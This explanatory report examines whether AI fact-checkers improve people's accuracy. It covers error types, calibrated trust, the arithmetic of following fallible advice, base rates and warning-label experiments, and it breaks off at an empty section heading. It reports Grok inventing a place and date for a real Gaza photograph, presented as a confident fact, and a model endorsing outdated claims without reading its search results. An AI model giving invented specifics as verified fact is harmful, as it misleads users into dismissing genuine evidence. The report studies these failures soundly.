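# AI fact-checking: does it make beliefs more accurate, and do people know when not to trust it?

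## What AI fact-checking is and what calibrated trust would look like

AI fact-checking is the use of artificial intelligence to judge whether factual claims are true and to tell people the result. Most current systems run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that writes answers in ordinary language. Examples include ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Professional fact-checkers did this work first and still do much of it, but they are slow and can cover only a small part of what circulates online. AI systems answer within seconds, on almost any claim, but some of their answers are wrong. Their effect on people's beliefs therefore depends both on how accurate they are and on whether people follow the correct answers and notice the wrong ones.

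### From professional fact-checkers to machines

The simplest form of correction is the warning label, a short notice on a post that its content is false or disputed. Meta used to pay outside organisations to check posts on Facebook and Instagram, and it based its labels on their fact-checkers' judgement. According to PolitiFact, one of those organisations, fact-checkers chose claims from material that Meta surfaced, did original reporting with primary sources and rated the posts. Meta then showed the misleading ones to fewer people and notified users who had shared them. In an automated version, a model rates the posts without anyone doing any reporting.

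In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end this programme in the United States. The Associated Press reported that Meta would replace it with notes by ordinary users, modelled on X's Community Notes. On X, volunteers write and rate short notes that add context to posts, and a note is shown publicly only if contributors who usually disagree rate it helpful. In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, hoping to end professional fact-checking there too. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its moderation decisions, objected that notes are not an adequate replacement, partly because the notes themselves often rely on fact-checking, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

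It is doubtful that the volunteers fill the gap. Meta counts more than 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 notes in the United States, or about one note for every 28 contributors, as Mündges (2026) calculates in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*. For *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) looked up posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram carried a corrective note, against 20.5% on X. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as it did under the old programme. Both can be true, since the volunteers may write about different things than AFP does.

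AI systems now also write notes for X's Community Notes, the crowdsourced program that Meta chose as its model in place of professional fact-checkers. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed that LLMs should write notes while only humans rate them, and X admitted its first AI writer in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who belong to the team that runs Community Notes, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that by June 2026 one system, X's own Community Writer, produced 52% of the helpful notes.

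Two other forms of AI fact-checking depend less on platforms' policies. A written verdict briefly judges a claim true, false or uncertain and gives reasons. A platform can print one under a headline, but users also ask for them, most visibly on X, where people reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" and get a public answer. In a corrective conversation, an LLM argues with one person over several turns and responds to that person's particular reasons for a belief. No newsroom could staff such conversations for every reader, so they add to professional fact-checking more than they replace it.

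### How an LLM checks a claim

A full fact-check has several steps, and each can go wrong in its own way. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) list four: detecting the claim, retrieving evidence, judging the claim and justifying the judgement. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), which describes a recurring research competition, adds another step, looking up whether someone has already checked the claim.

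Identifying the claim to check is often difficult. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes election rumours that consist of a photograph of discarded envelopes and a hint that someone is destroying votes. The bot has to work out what the post alleges, and where and when it supposedly happened. A system that checked only whether the envelopes were real could be right about them without checking whether anyone had destroyed votes.

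A chatbot can get a fact-check wrong because it doesn't search the web. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT about the capture, and it replied that it hadn't happened. This is a wrong flag, meaning that the corrector marks a true claim as false. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that researchers at Columbia's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the raid, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. The model had probably not been retrained in between, so the researchers attribute the different answers to inconsistent decisions about when to search.

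A system can also search without reading the pages it finds. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested models on 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended. On 8 August 2026 they asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a light OpenAI model, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of them and judged the claim accurate. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March, so this was a missed falsehood, the opposite of a wrong flag. Across seven model set-ups given identical search results, answers based only on search snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. Reading seems to be part of the reason for the difference, since one model endorsed 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the page itself, and none when the researchers pasted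 the page into the prompt.

Sometimes a search can't help because the evidence isn't accessible online. DiResta found that state and local government sites frequently block bots, and on election day the officials who know what happened are busy running the election. The main advantage of AI fact-checking is speed, but in the first hour of a rumour nobody has yet published the evidence needed to check it.

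An AI fact-checker can give the wrong verdict even when it has the right evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) traced 293 claims through a checker built on a small open model. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The system retrieved the sentence that refutes this, and the model's written reasoning reached the right conclusion, but the model entered "supported" as its verdict. A safety rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no passage supported the claim. In a set-up that made the evidence easy to find, the checker returned "not enough information" on 34 claims that had a definite answer, and it had the complete evidence for 33 of them. That verdict can therefore mean either that the evidence is thin or that the checker mishandled it. Search also affects accuracy, which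 fell by 17 to 29 percentage points when the same checker had to work from full source collections.

How the errors divide between true and false claims matters as much as their number. DeVerna and colleagues had ChatGPT 3.5, an early model without web search, judge 40 political headlines:

| | Verdict "true" | Verdict "unsure" | Verdict "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 (wrong flags) |
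| 20 false headlines | 0 (missed falsehoods) | 2 | 18 |

The model caught 90% of the false claims but confirmed only 15% of the true ones, so the first figure is accurate but misleading on its own. That model is now several generations old, and Luna answered 93.5% of plain questions correctly in its normal search mode, but newer systems still miss falsehoods. PolitiFact (2025) found that in July 2025 Grok labeled AI-generated pictures of Egyptians throwing bottles of food into the sea for Gaza as genuine. A real video of a man doing this had made the fakes plausible.

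The last step, the explanation, makes an error more convincing. In DW's *Fact check* (2025), journalists at the German broadcaster traced a picture of a girl begging for food to an Associated Press photographer, who took it in Gaza City on 26 July 2025. Grok had placed it near Sinjar mountain in Iraq and dated it to 10 August 2014. The invented date is more persuasive than a bare "false" would have been. Adding a citation doesn't prove that an answer is correct. When Walters and colleagues asked for answers with sources, the cited page contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 citations attached to outdated answers, but in only 6 of 694 attached to current ones. Readers who open the link can therefore often catch an outdated answer.

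### Why belief in true claims counts

Researchers measure discernment, which is the share of true claims a person believes minus the share of false claims they believe. Counting only false beliefs would make a fact-checker look successful even if it made people disbelieve everything.

Suppose a woman reads ten true headlines and ten false ones, and believes seven of the true and four of the false. Her discernment is 70% − 40% = 30 points. A fact-checker then reduces the number of false headlines she believes to two. If she still believes seven true ones, her discernment rises to 70% − 20% = 50 points. If she has also become warier and believes only five true ones, it is back to 50% − 20% = 30 points. If she believes only three, it drops to 10. A study that measured only belief in false headlines would show the same improvement in all three cases. Believing every headline and believing none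 both score zero, because neither separates true from false. The measure works only for claims whose truth has been settled, which excludes most current rumours, and it gives a celebrity hoax the same weight as a false claim about a vaccine.

People also often doubt things that are true. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 67 experimental articles in which people were worse at recognising true news than false news. The paper also reports on posts on X that users had asked Grok to verify. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok rated true or false, it rated 51.4% true. These verdicts could be wrong, although a second AI system, Perplexity, agreed with most of a sample of them. If they are roughly right, about half of the posts that people doubted enough to check needed no correction. Existing fact-checking institutions do little to help people who doubt true claims. Only 11%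 of PolitiFact's articles give a verdict of "true" or "mostly true", and X's rules prevent notes that vouch for a post from appearing under it.

### Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

Trust is a person's stated or felt confidence in a corrector. Reliance is how far the person's judgement follows the corrector's. The two can easily differ, since someone may think highly of a chatbot but never consult it, or think it unreliable but go along with it because checking would take ten minutes. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how far people said they relied on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so self-reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. A survey in which most people say they distrust AI fact checks is therefore weak evidence that they ignore them.

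Measuring reliance takes some care, because a person who agrees with the AI may already have held that view. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies. In 20 of them, people made decisions in stages, which lets researchers compare their judgement before and after the AI's advice.

Overreliance means following the corrector when it is wrong, as the X users did when they repeated Grok's story about Iraq and dismissed a genuine photograph from Gaza as misinformation. Underreliance means ignoring the corrector when it is right. *AI, Take the Wheel (2026)* found examples in quiz games where teams of people consulted two AI systems. Teams passed up correct advice on only 3.9% of the occasions when it could have helped them, but this rose to 64.5% when one system gave the correct answer and the other agreed with the team's wrong one.

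The idea of calibrated trust comes from research on operators of industrial automation, who had to decide when to depend on their equipment. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), that research considers trust appropriate when it is caused by the system's trustworthiness. Researchers usually test this by varying how good the system is and checking whether people rely more on better versions. Trust in an AI fact-checker is calibrated when people rely on it heavily where it is usually right and little where it is usually wrong.

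Raees and Papangelis favour a stricter standard, under which people must tell correct advice from incorrect advice case by case. That is a good ideal, but a reader who could always do it would have little need for a fact-checker. Calibration requires only some knowledge of where the errors cluster. In the test of 40 headlines, 18 of ChatGPT's 22 "false" verdicts were right, and 13 of its 15 "unsure" verdicts concerned true headlines, though the proportions would shift with a different mix of headlines. A calibrated reader of that system would take "false" as strong but not conclusive evidence, and would not read "unsure" as "false". The same reader might rely on a chatbot for a claim about the last century and look elsewhere for one about this morning's news.

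### Five harms that go by the name of backfire

People now use "backfire" loosely for anything that goes wrong after a correction. The term covers at least five different problems, which call for different remedies.

A backfire effect, in the strict sense, occurs when a correction moves someone's belief away from what the correction says. For example, a man who thinks a vaccine causes infertility might read a rebuttal and become more convinced that it does. If this happened often, it would be a reason to correct people less. But the meta-analyses and multi-country experiments that Wack and Warren cite found that corrections can reduce belief in false claims, so backfire is at least not the normal result.

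Deference to a wrong correction is the opposite of backfire. People accept what the corrector says, but the corrector is mistaken, as with the Gaza photograph. Gentler wording or a more sympathetic messenger, the usual suggestions for preventing backfire, could make this harm worse by making the wrong correction more persuasive.

Fact-checking can also make people doubt true claims, even when the fact-checks are accurate. A reader who sees many falsehoods exposed may conclude that little can be believed and trust accurate reports less. Wack and Warren cite survey experiments by Hoes and colleagues in which fact checks, media-literacy lessons and coverage of misinformation reduced belief in false information but also made factual information less credible to participants.

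The implied truth effect is false confidence in unlabelled claims, which arises when readers take the absence of a warning as a sign that a claim has been checked and found true. Pennycook and colleagues reported it in 2020 for unlabelled headlines that appeared alongside labelled ones. The harm it could do depends on the share of false claims that are labelled. Notes appeared on 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP had checked, so a reader who was reassured by a missing note would have been wrong to be on nearly all the rest.

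Losing one's own skill is the slowest of these harms to develop. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a single lapse of judgement from habitually deferring to AI. The paper accepts that losing mental arithmetic to calculators matters little for most people, because calculators are highly reliable and arithmetic is a narrow skill. But weighing evidence is a broad skill, LLMs are not yet as reliable as calculators, and people whose judgement has weakened are less able to catch the next error. The argument is plausible, but an experiment that measures belief once, with the verdict still on the screen, cannot test it. Researchers would have to let people use the tool for a while, take it away and test how well they judge new claims.

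## When following a fallible fact-checker makes people more accurate

People who follow an AI fact-checker will sometimes accept its mistakes, but they can still be more accurate than if they ignored it, because it also corrects some of their own. Whether they are more accurate overall depends on how often the AI is right when they disagree with it.

### Only disagreements can change accuracy

When a person and an AI each judge whether a claim is true or false, following the AI changes the person's answer only if they disagree. In that case exactly one of them is right, so switching to the AI's answer either corrects a mistake or creates one. Over many claims, switching raises accuracy only if the AI is right in more than half of the disagreements where the person switches. For this reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as following the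 AI when the two disagree.

Suppose a man gets 60 of 100 claims right and an AI gets 80 right. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that the AI does equally well on the claims he gets right and the claims he gets wrong. The 100 claims then divide like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Man right | 48 | 12 |
| Man wrong | 32 | 8 |

They disagree on 44 claims, and the AI is right on 32 of those. If he ignores the AI, he scores 60%. If he always follows it, he gains 32 claims and loses 12, which brings him to 80%. If he picked the right side of every disagreement, he would score 92%, missing only the 8 claims that both get wrong. If he switches to the AI's answer on a random fraction r of the disagreements, he scores 60% + 20r on average. Tossing a coin each time would therefore bring him to 70%, even though he would have no idea when the AI was right.

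Most people are neither random nor perfect at judging advice. Let h be the share of the 32 correct pieces of advice that he accepts, and f the share of the 12 wrong ones. His score out of 100 is then 60 + 32h − 12f. Because wrong advice is fairly rare here, he can be bad at spotting it without lowering his score. If he accepted only 30% of the correct advice and 80% of the wrong advice, he would still score 60, the same as if he had never asked.

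How often people follow an AI is a poor guide to how accurate they become. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow 66.7% of its recommendations. They score 100% if they override it only when it is wrong, but 33.3% if they override it only when it is right. If they always followed the AI, their accuracy would equal its 66.7%.

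### Shared errors and weaker checkers

The example assumes that the man's errors and the AI's are independent, but some claims are hard for everyone. The next table repeats the example with different correlations between their errors. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are independent, and higher values mean that the man and the AI tend to miss the same claims.

| | AI right, man wrong | Man right, AI wrong | Always follow the AI | Always pick the right side |
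|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 32 | 12 | 80% | 92% |
| Errors correlate at 0.41 | 24 | 4 | 80% | 84% |
| AI errs only where the man errs | 20 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Man 80% right, AI 60%, independent errors | 12 | 32 | 60% | 92% |

Always following the AI gives 80% accuracy in each of the first three rows. The gain from doing so is the AI's accuracy minus the man's, however much their errors overlap. The more their errors overlap, the less he gains from judging well when to follow the AI. In the third row he gains nothing from that judgement and should always accept the AI's answer. In the last row the AI is less accurate than he is, and switching at random lowers his accuracy from 80% to 80% − 20r. That could happen to a specialist asking about her own field, or to an eyewitness asking about an event that nobody has reported yet.

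The figure of 0.41 comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), which compared AI models with committees of three people. The committees were right 62.5% of the time and the AI 65.3%. Always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have raised accuracy to 78% to 79%. Two AI models had more errors in common (0.60), so choosing between their answers in the same way would have reached only 74.9%. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) found the same pattern when people and models tried to spot synthetic images. The correlation was 0.66 to 0.84 between models, but only 0.26 to 0.34 between models and people. Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer may therefore learn less from a second chatbot than from a competent person. It is also difficult to make a model err differently from people. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that prompts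 asking for contrarian reasoning or for corrections of likely human errors did not work reliably.

Actual methods of choosing between an AI's answer and a person's often fall far short of perfect selection. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested GPT-5-mini and human volunteers on questions about knowledge, factuality, long documents and deception. The AI was wrong and the people right on 8.9% of the items, so perfect selection could have added up to 8.9 points. Choosing between their answers based on confidence added 0.4 points, from 68.9% to 69.3%. The model was about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence was little help in finding its mistakes.

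The same idea worked better on a task closer to fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI with web search and a pool of human raters judge 1,918 AI-written sentences. The AI was right on 87.7% and the raters' majority vote on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the raters' judgments for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. This rule is a form of calibrated trust, and it worked because the AI was less accurate when it was less confident. Still, it was only 1.6 points more accurate than deferring to the AI on every sentence, which was already 7.1 points more accurate than relying on the raters alone.

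### When most posts are true

So far the example has ignored whether the claims are true or false. That matters for any system that scans a whole feed, because most posts are not false.

If 50 of 1,000 posts are false, a checker that catches 90% of the false posts and wrongly flags 10% of the 950 true ones will make 45 correct flags and 95 wrong ones. About two in three of its 140 flags are therefore wrong, even though it classifies 900 of the 1,000 posts correctly, an overall accuracy of 90%.

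*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the general formula. If π is the share of items that are false, TPR the share of false items that the checker flags and FPR the share of true items that it flags, then

share of flags that are right = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

Even people who work with such numbers find this unintuitive. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) cites the standard example of breast cancer screening, where a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive once have it. Physicians asked for that figure often give the 80% detection rate instead.

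The 5% in the example is invented but plausible. For *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026), professional fact-checkers labelled almost 12,000 posts from France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Among posts on public affairs, the share with false or misleading claims was 1.3% on LinkedIn, 8.7% on X, 11.9% on Facebook and 20.1% on TikTok. The researchers found most posts through keywords, some chosen for their link to misinformation, so the share in an ordinary feed is probably lower. At the measured rates, about 11% of the example checker's flags would be right on LinkedIn, 46% on X and 69% on TikTok.

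The same checker would look much better in a typical experiment, where half the items are false and 90% of its flags would be right. *The news we use* (Webster, Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 881 psychological studies of fake news. Of the 542 that showed people both true and false items, 315 used equal numbers of each, and only 71 used more true items than false ones. An even split is a sensible way to measure both kinds of error, but it makes wrong flags rarer than they would be in a feed. Some researchers do vary the mix. *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* compared sets in which 50%, 20% and 12.5% of the posts were false.

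Even when a reader defers completely and the checker is equally good, the mix of true and false headlines can determine whether deference helps or harms. Suppose again that a reader believes 70% of true headlines and 40% of false ones, and that her errors are independent of the checker's. The checker only attaches warning labels, and she stops believing whatever it labels. Out of 1,000 headlines that are half false, she drops 180 false beliefs and 35 true ones, so her accuracy rises by 14.5 points. Out of 1,000 with only 50 false, she drops 18 false beliefs and about 67 true ones, so her accuracy falls by about 5 points.

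Her discernment rises from 30 to 59 points in both cases, which hides the difference, because discernment gives the 50 false headlines as much weight as the 950 true ones. That makes sense if believing a falsehood does much more damage than doubting a truth, but researchers who report only discernment choose this weighting without saying so.

Two things reduce the problem. First, a checker can also tell people which claims are true. If the reader accepted those verdicts too, she would be right 90% of the time in either set, up from 65% or 69.5%. Second, people don't ask about random posts. In Wack and Warren's study, Grok rated nearly half of the posts it was asked about as false. The even split between true and false claims in laboratory studies is therefore a fair model of checks that people request, but a poor model of labels that a platform applies to everything.

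### Advice compared with independent judgements

If people are poor at deciding when to follow an AI, one remedy is a procedure that doesn't require them to decide. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary AI advice with one such procedure, called the hybrid confirmation tree. One person and the AI judge a case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

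The team used ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, some made with AI advice and some without. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying reviews, predicting rearrest, spotting deepfakes and judging news headlines. For every case, the researchers paired up the unaided judges in all possible ways, worked out what the procedure would have decided, and compared its accuracy with that of people who had received advice. The procedure did better in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.3.

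Most of the gain came from correct advice that people had refused. When the AI correctly contradicted people, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time, whereas independent tiebreakers sided with the AI 71% of the time. People were better than the tiebreakers at rejecting wrong advice, doing so 80% of the time compared with 47%. But the AI correctly contradicted people in 21% of all cases and wrongly contradicted them in only 13%, so in these experiments their caution caused more errors than it prevented.

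In the first example, those acceptance rates (h = 0.34 and f = 0.20) give the man a score of 68.5%. The tiebreak procedure would give 74.4% if the second person is also right 60% of the time and errs independently. Always following the AI would give 80%. The procedure beats typical advice-taking, but it may not beat always following the AI when the AI is much more accurate than the people. In an earlier paper on the method, *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) showed that it helps most when people and AI are about equally accurate and do not make the same mistakes.

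The procedure also did better than explained advice in most comparisons. In 16 further conditions where the AI gave reasons for its answer, the procedure was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and worse in three. All three losses came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, in which the AI was right 87% of the time. Unaided people were right only 51% of the time, barely better than chance, so they had little to add as tiebreakers.

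The evidence for fact-checking is thin. The data on headlines come from DeVerna and colleagues' experiment with ChatGPT 3.5, where the gain was 3.0 points (interval −4.2 to 9.9), so it could easily be zero. Berger and colleagues also counted every "unsure" verdict as a wrong answer, although it isn't false advice, and this put the AI's accuracy at 52%. The procedure also needs a second person in 20% to 49% of cases (48% for the headlines). A platform deciding which posts to label could pay for that, but someone reading alone at home can't use the procedure.

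### Deferring to AI and being harmed by it

Evidence that people defer to AI is therefore not evidence that AI makes them less accurate. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference. Its 240 participants judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only the AI's verdict. Others also saw its reasons, the separate verdicts it reached from the photographs and from the technical details, or both.

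Participants who saw everything were right 66.9% of the time, against 61.8% for those who saw only the verdict. They were no better at telling good advice from bad, but they followed the AI more often. They accepted correct advice 77.4% of the time instead of 67.8%, and rejected wrong advice 35.4% of the time instead of 43.8%. This was no improvement by the case-by-case standard that Raees and Papangelis favour, even though accuracy rose. Accuracy would have reached 75% if everyone had accepted all of the AI's advice. Across all the groups, overriding the AI introduced an error about twice as often as it removed one. The study was about car prices rather than news, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on the subject.

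An experiment can also make deference look worse than it is. Suppose researchers plant errors in half of an AI's answers to see whether people notice, and people accept every answer. Participants who would have scored 60% alone now score 50%, so the AI seems to have harmed them. If the AI were right 80% of the time, the same behavior would raise their score from 60% to 80%. Planted errors work well for measuring how often people accept wrong answers. To estimate harm, researchers must also know how often the AI is wrong on the claims people bring to it, and what those people would have believed without it.

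When people all defer to the same AI, each person can become more accurate while their majority judgment becomes less accurate. If 101 people are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all follow an AI that is right 80% of the time, each person improves to 80%, but the majority drops to 80% because everyone makes the same mistakes. Real crowds fall well short of 98% because people tend to believe the same falsehoods, but the loss could still matter for any system that relies on many people checking one another.

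## Experiments with warning labels

Researchers have tested warning labels for about a decade. Most experiments used labels from professional fact-checkers. In others, researchers chose which posts to label and told participants that the labels came from an AI. Those results show how people respond to labels attributed to an AI, not how well any AI system checks facts.

### How much labels change belief and sharing

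In a typical experiment, everyone sees a mix of true and false posts, but only a randomly chosen group sees labels on some of the false ones. The researchers then compare the two groups' ratings. Martel and Rand (*Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, 2023) reviewed this research and concluded that labels generally reduce belief in false posts and their spread, across party lines. How much the labels help depends on the content and on how platforms implement them.

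*Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants in the United States. In ten experiments, participants judged whether headlines were accurate, and in the other eleven they said whether they would share them. Labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. These are relative reductions, so if 40 in 100 people believed a false headline without a label, about 29 would believe it with one.

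The main question was whether labels also work on people who distrust fact-checkers. Participants answered eight questions about their trust, such as how often they could rely on professional fact-checkers to check the news fairly. Among the most distrustful, labels still reduced belief by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7%. Distrust cut the effect on belief by about half and the effect on sharing by about a third. The finding about distrust and sharing is less certain, because an earlier analysis in Martel's master's thesis (2023) found no evidence that trust changed the labels' effect on sharing.

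*Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2024) lists several of the two researchers' possible explanations for why people follow labels from fact-checkers they distrust. People may accept that one headline is false while remaining sceptical of fact-checkers in general, or they may worry about looking foolish if they share it. Some Republicans may say they distrust fact-checkers mainly because their party's leaders do. Others may trust fact-checkers' skill but not their choice of what to check. A label may also prompt people to reread the headline and notice other signs that it is false. The experiments can't separate these explanations, which have different implications for AI. A system that checked every post would avoid the complaint about selection but would still face complaints about biased verdicts.

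Evidence from real platforms is weaker. *Fact-checking works* (2024), by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, cites Meta's figures for Facebook and Instagram users who were about to share a post when they saw a warning that a fact-checker had found it false. At least 53% of those users in Europe, and 59% in Spain, decided not to share it. These figures have no comparison group, and any message asking people to confirm before sharing would probably stop some of them.

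Correcting a belief also doesn't necessarily undo the harm it caused. In a study led by Michael Hameleers, a communication researcher at the University of Amsterdam, manipulated videos reduced support for the politicians they targeted even when viewers suspected the footage was fake. Fact-checks did not fully repair the damage (reported in Petrova, 2026, *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*).

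### The rise and decline of the backfire effect

Much of the fear that corrections backfire comes from a 2010 paper by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, which tested a correction of George W. Bush's false statements about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Strong conservatives who read the correction believed the false claim more than strong conservatives who didn't, as Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) recount in *The Implied Truth Effect*. A popular explanation was motivated reasoning, the idea that people defend their political identity by resisting facts that threaten it. If motivated reasoning fully explained how people respond to corrections, labels would be least useful on falsehoods that flatter the reader's own side, where they are most needed.

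Later researchers mostly failed to find the effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people, testing corrections on 52 issues where they seemed likely to backfire, and none did. Nyhan looked for the effect again with other colleagues and did not find it either.

Pennycook and colleagues tested whether warning labels work less well on false headlines that suit people's politics, as motivated reasoning predicts. They recruited 5,271 Americans online in 2017 and converted their ratings of headlines' accuracy to a scale from 0 to 1. A notice that fact-checkers disputed a false headline lowered its rating by 0.043 if it suited the participant's politics and by 0.023 if it didn't. Part of the difference arises because participants believed the headlines that suited their politics more to begin with, so those ratings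 had further to fall. But the drop for those headlines was also larger as a proportion of the starting rating (17% against 12%), the opposite of the prediction.

Unreliable measurement can explain some of the apparent backfires. Briony Swire-Thompson, Joseph DeGutis and David Lazer made this argument in a 2020 review, pointing to studies that measured a belief with a single question. People don't answer such a question exactly the same way twice. Suppose that each time someone rates a belief, the rating is equally likely to be one point too high, correct or one point too low. If a correction does nothing, a third of people will still give a higher rating afterwards, which looks like a backfire. If the correction lowers everyone's real belief by a full point, one person in nine will still seem more convinced than before. Comparing the averages of large groups removes most of this noise, but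 chance differences can remain large in a small subgroup, such as the strong conservatives in one experiment.

Nyhan's recent work reflects the change. Nyhan, Stainfield and Weaver (2024), in *Correcting U.S. Election Misinformation*, write that corrections have reduced misperceptions about issues such as climate change and public health. Nyhan also co-wrote the review by Blair, Gottlieb and colleagues (2023), which drew on 176 experimental estimates of 11 ways to combat misinformation. The most consistent evidence favoured debunking false claims and "prebunking", or warning people about them in advance.

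The evidence supports only a narrower version of the original idea. Corrections work less well on people who distrust the corrector, and a few people may become more convinced of a false claim even when beliefs improve on average. Public correction may also provoke a reaction that has little to do with belief. In a 2021 field experiment on Twitter, Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues found that a correction from another user led people who had posted false political news to share more low-quality, partisan and toxic content. They may have been angry or embarrassed rather than more certain of the claim. That is a reason to be careful about who corrects people and in front of whom, but not to leave posts unlabelled.

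### What labels do to unlabelled posts

A label can also change how people judge the posts around it. Pennycook and colleagues give a formal model of this implied truth effect.

A simplified version assumes that fact-checkers make no mistakes and label only what they find to be false. Let p be the probability that a reader gives a headline before seeing whether it has a label, and c the chance, in her view, that someone has checked it. If there is no label, she should now believe the headline with probability

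p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

Suppose a reader starts out thinking a headline is 50% likely to be true, and fact-checkers label only false headlines. If she thinks they check three quarters of all headlines, her belief in an unlabelled one should rise to 80%. If she thinks they check 3%, it should rise only to 51%. Believing unlabelled headlines more is therefore reasonable, and it misleads people only when they overestimate how much fact-checkers cover. One remedy under this model is to label true headlines as well. A missing label then shows only that nobody has checked the headline, so belief should stay at 50%.

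The 2017 experiment tested the first prediction. Participants saw 12 true and 12 false headlines in the style of Facebook posts, and for a randomly chosen group, six of the false ones carried the words "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". False headlines had an average accuracy rating of 0.220 in the group that saw no labels. In the group that saw labels, the average was 0.187 for labelled false headlines and 0.229 for unlabelled false ones. True headlines averaged 0.530 without labels in the set and 0.542 with them. The effect on unlabelled headlines was about a third as large as the effect on labelled ones. Both effects were small, perhaps because many participants overlooked or misunderstood the notice.

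A second experiment, with 1,568 people who said they would share political content on social media, used a red "FALSE" stamp instead. One group saw the stamp on 12 of 16 false headlines. Another group also saw a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of 16 true headlines. The table shows how often participants said they would consider sharing a headline.

| | No labels | "FALSE" labels only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" labels |
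|---|---|---|---|
| False headline, labelled | 29.8% | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False headline, unlabelled | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True headline, unlabelled | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True headline, labelled | 40.9% | none shown | 46.0% |

The more explicit label nearly halved the sharing of labelled falsehoods, but it also increased the sharing of unlabelled ones by 6.4 points. Adding "TRUE" labels removed that increase, as the model predicted. It also reduced the share of people who said that fact-checkers had verified the unlabelled headlines, from 38.3% with "FALSE" labels alone to 16.0% with both labels.

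Whether labels do harm overall depends on what share of falsehoods they cover. Pennycook and colleagues estimate that labeling fewer than a third of false headlines would increase the average belief in fake news and its spread. The sharing figures in the table give almost the same threshold, 32%. But that calculation leaves out true headlines, which also benefit from the implied truth effect. Without labels, participants were 11.1 points more willing to share true headlines than false ones. With "FALSE" labels only, that gap would be wider if the labels covered more than about 14% of falsehoods. Mantzarlis checked posts that AFP had examined and found notes on 20.5% of those on X, which is between the two thresholds, and on 3.0% of those on Instagram, which is below both.

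These thresholds probably exaggerate the danger at low coverage. Participants in the second experiment read that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines, so they had good reason to treat a missing label as informative. Instagram users who rarely see a note may draw no conclusion from its absence. Still, the experiment is relevant to AI systems because they could label true posts too, which human fact-checkers seldom have time to do, although labeling more posts also creates more opportunities for error.

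### When doubt spreads to true news

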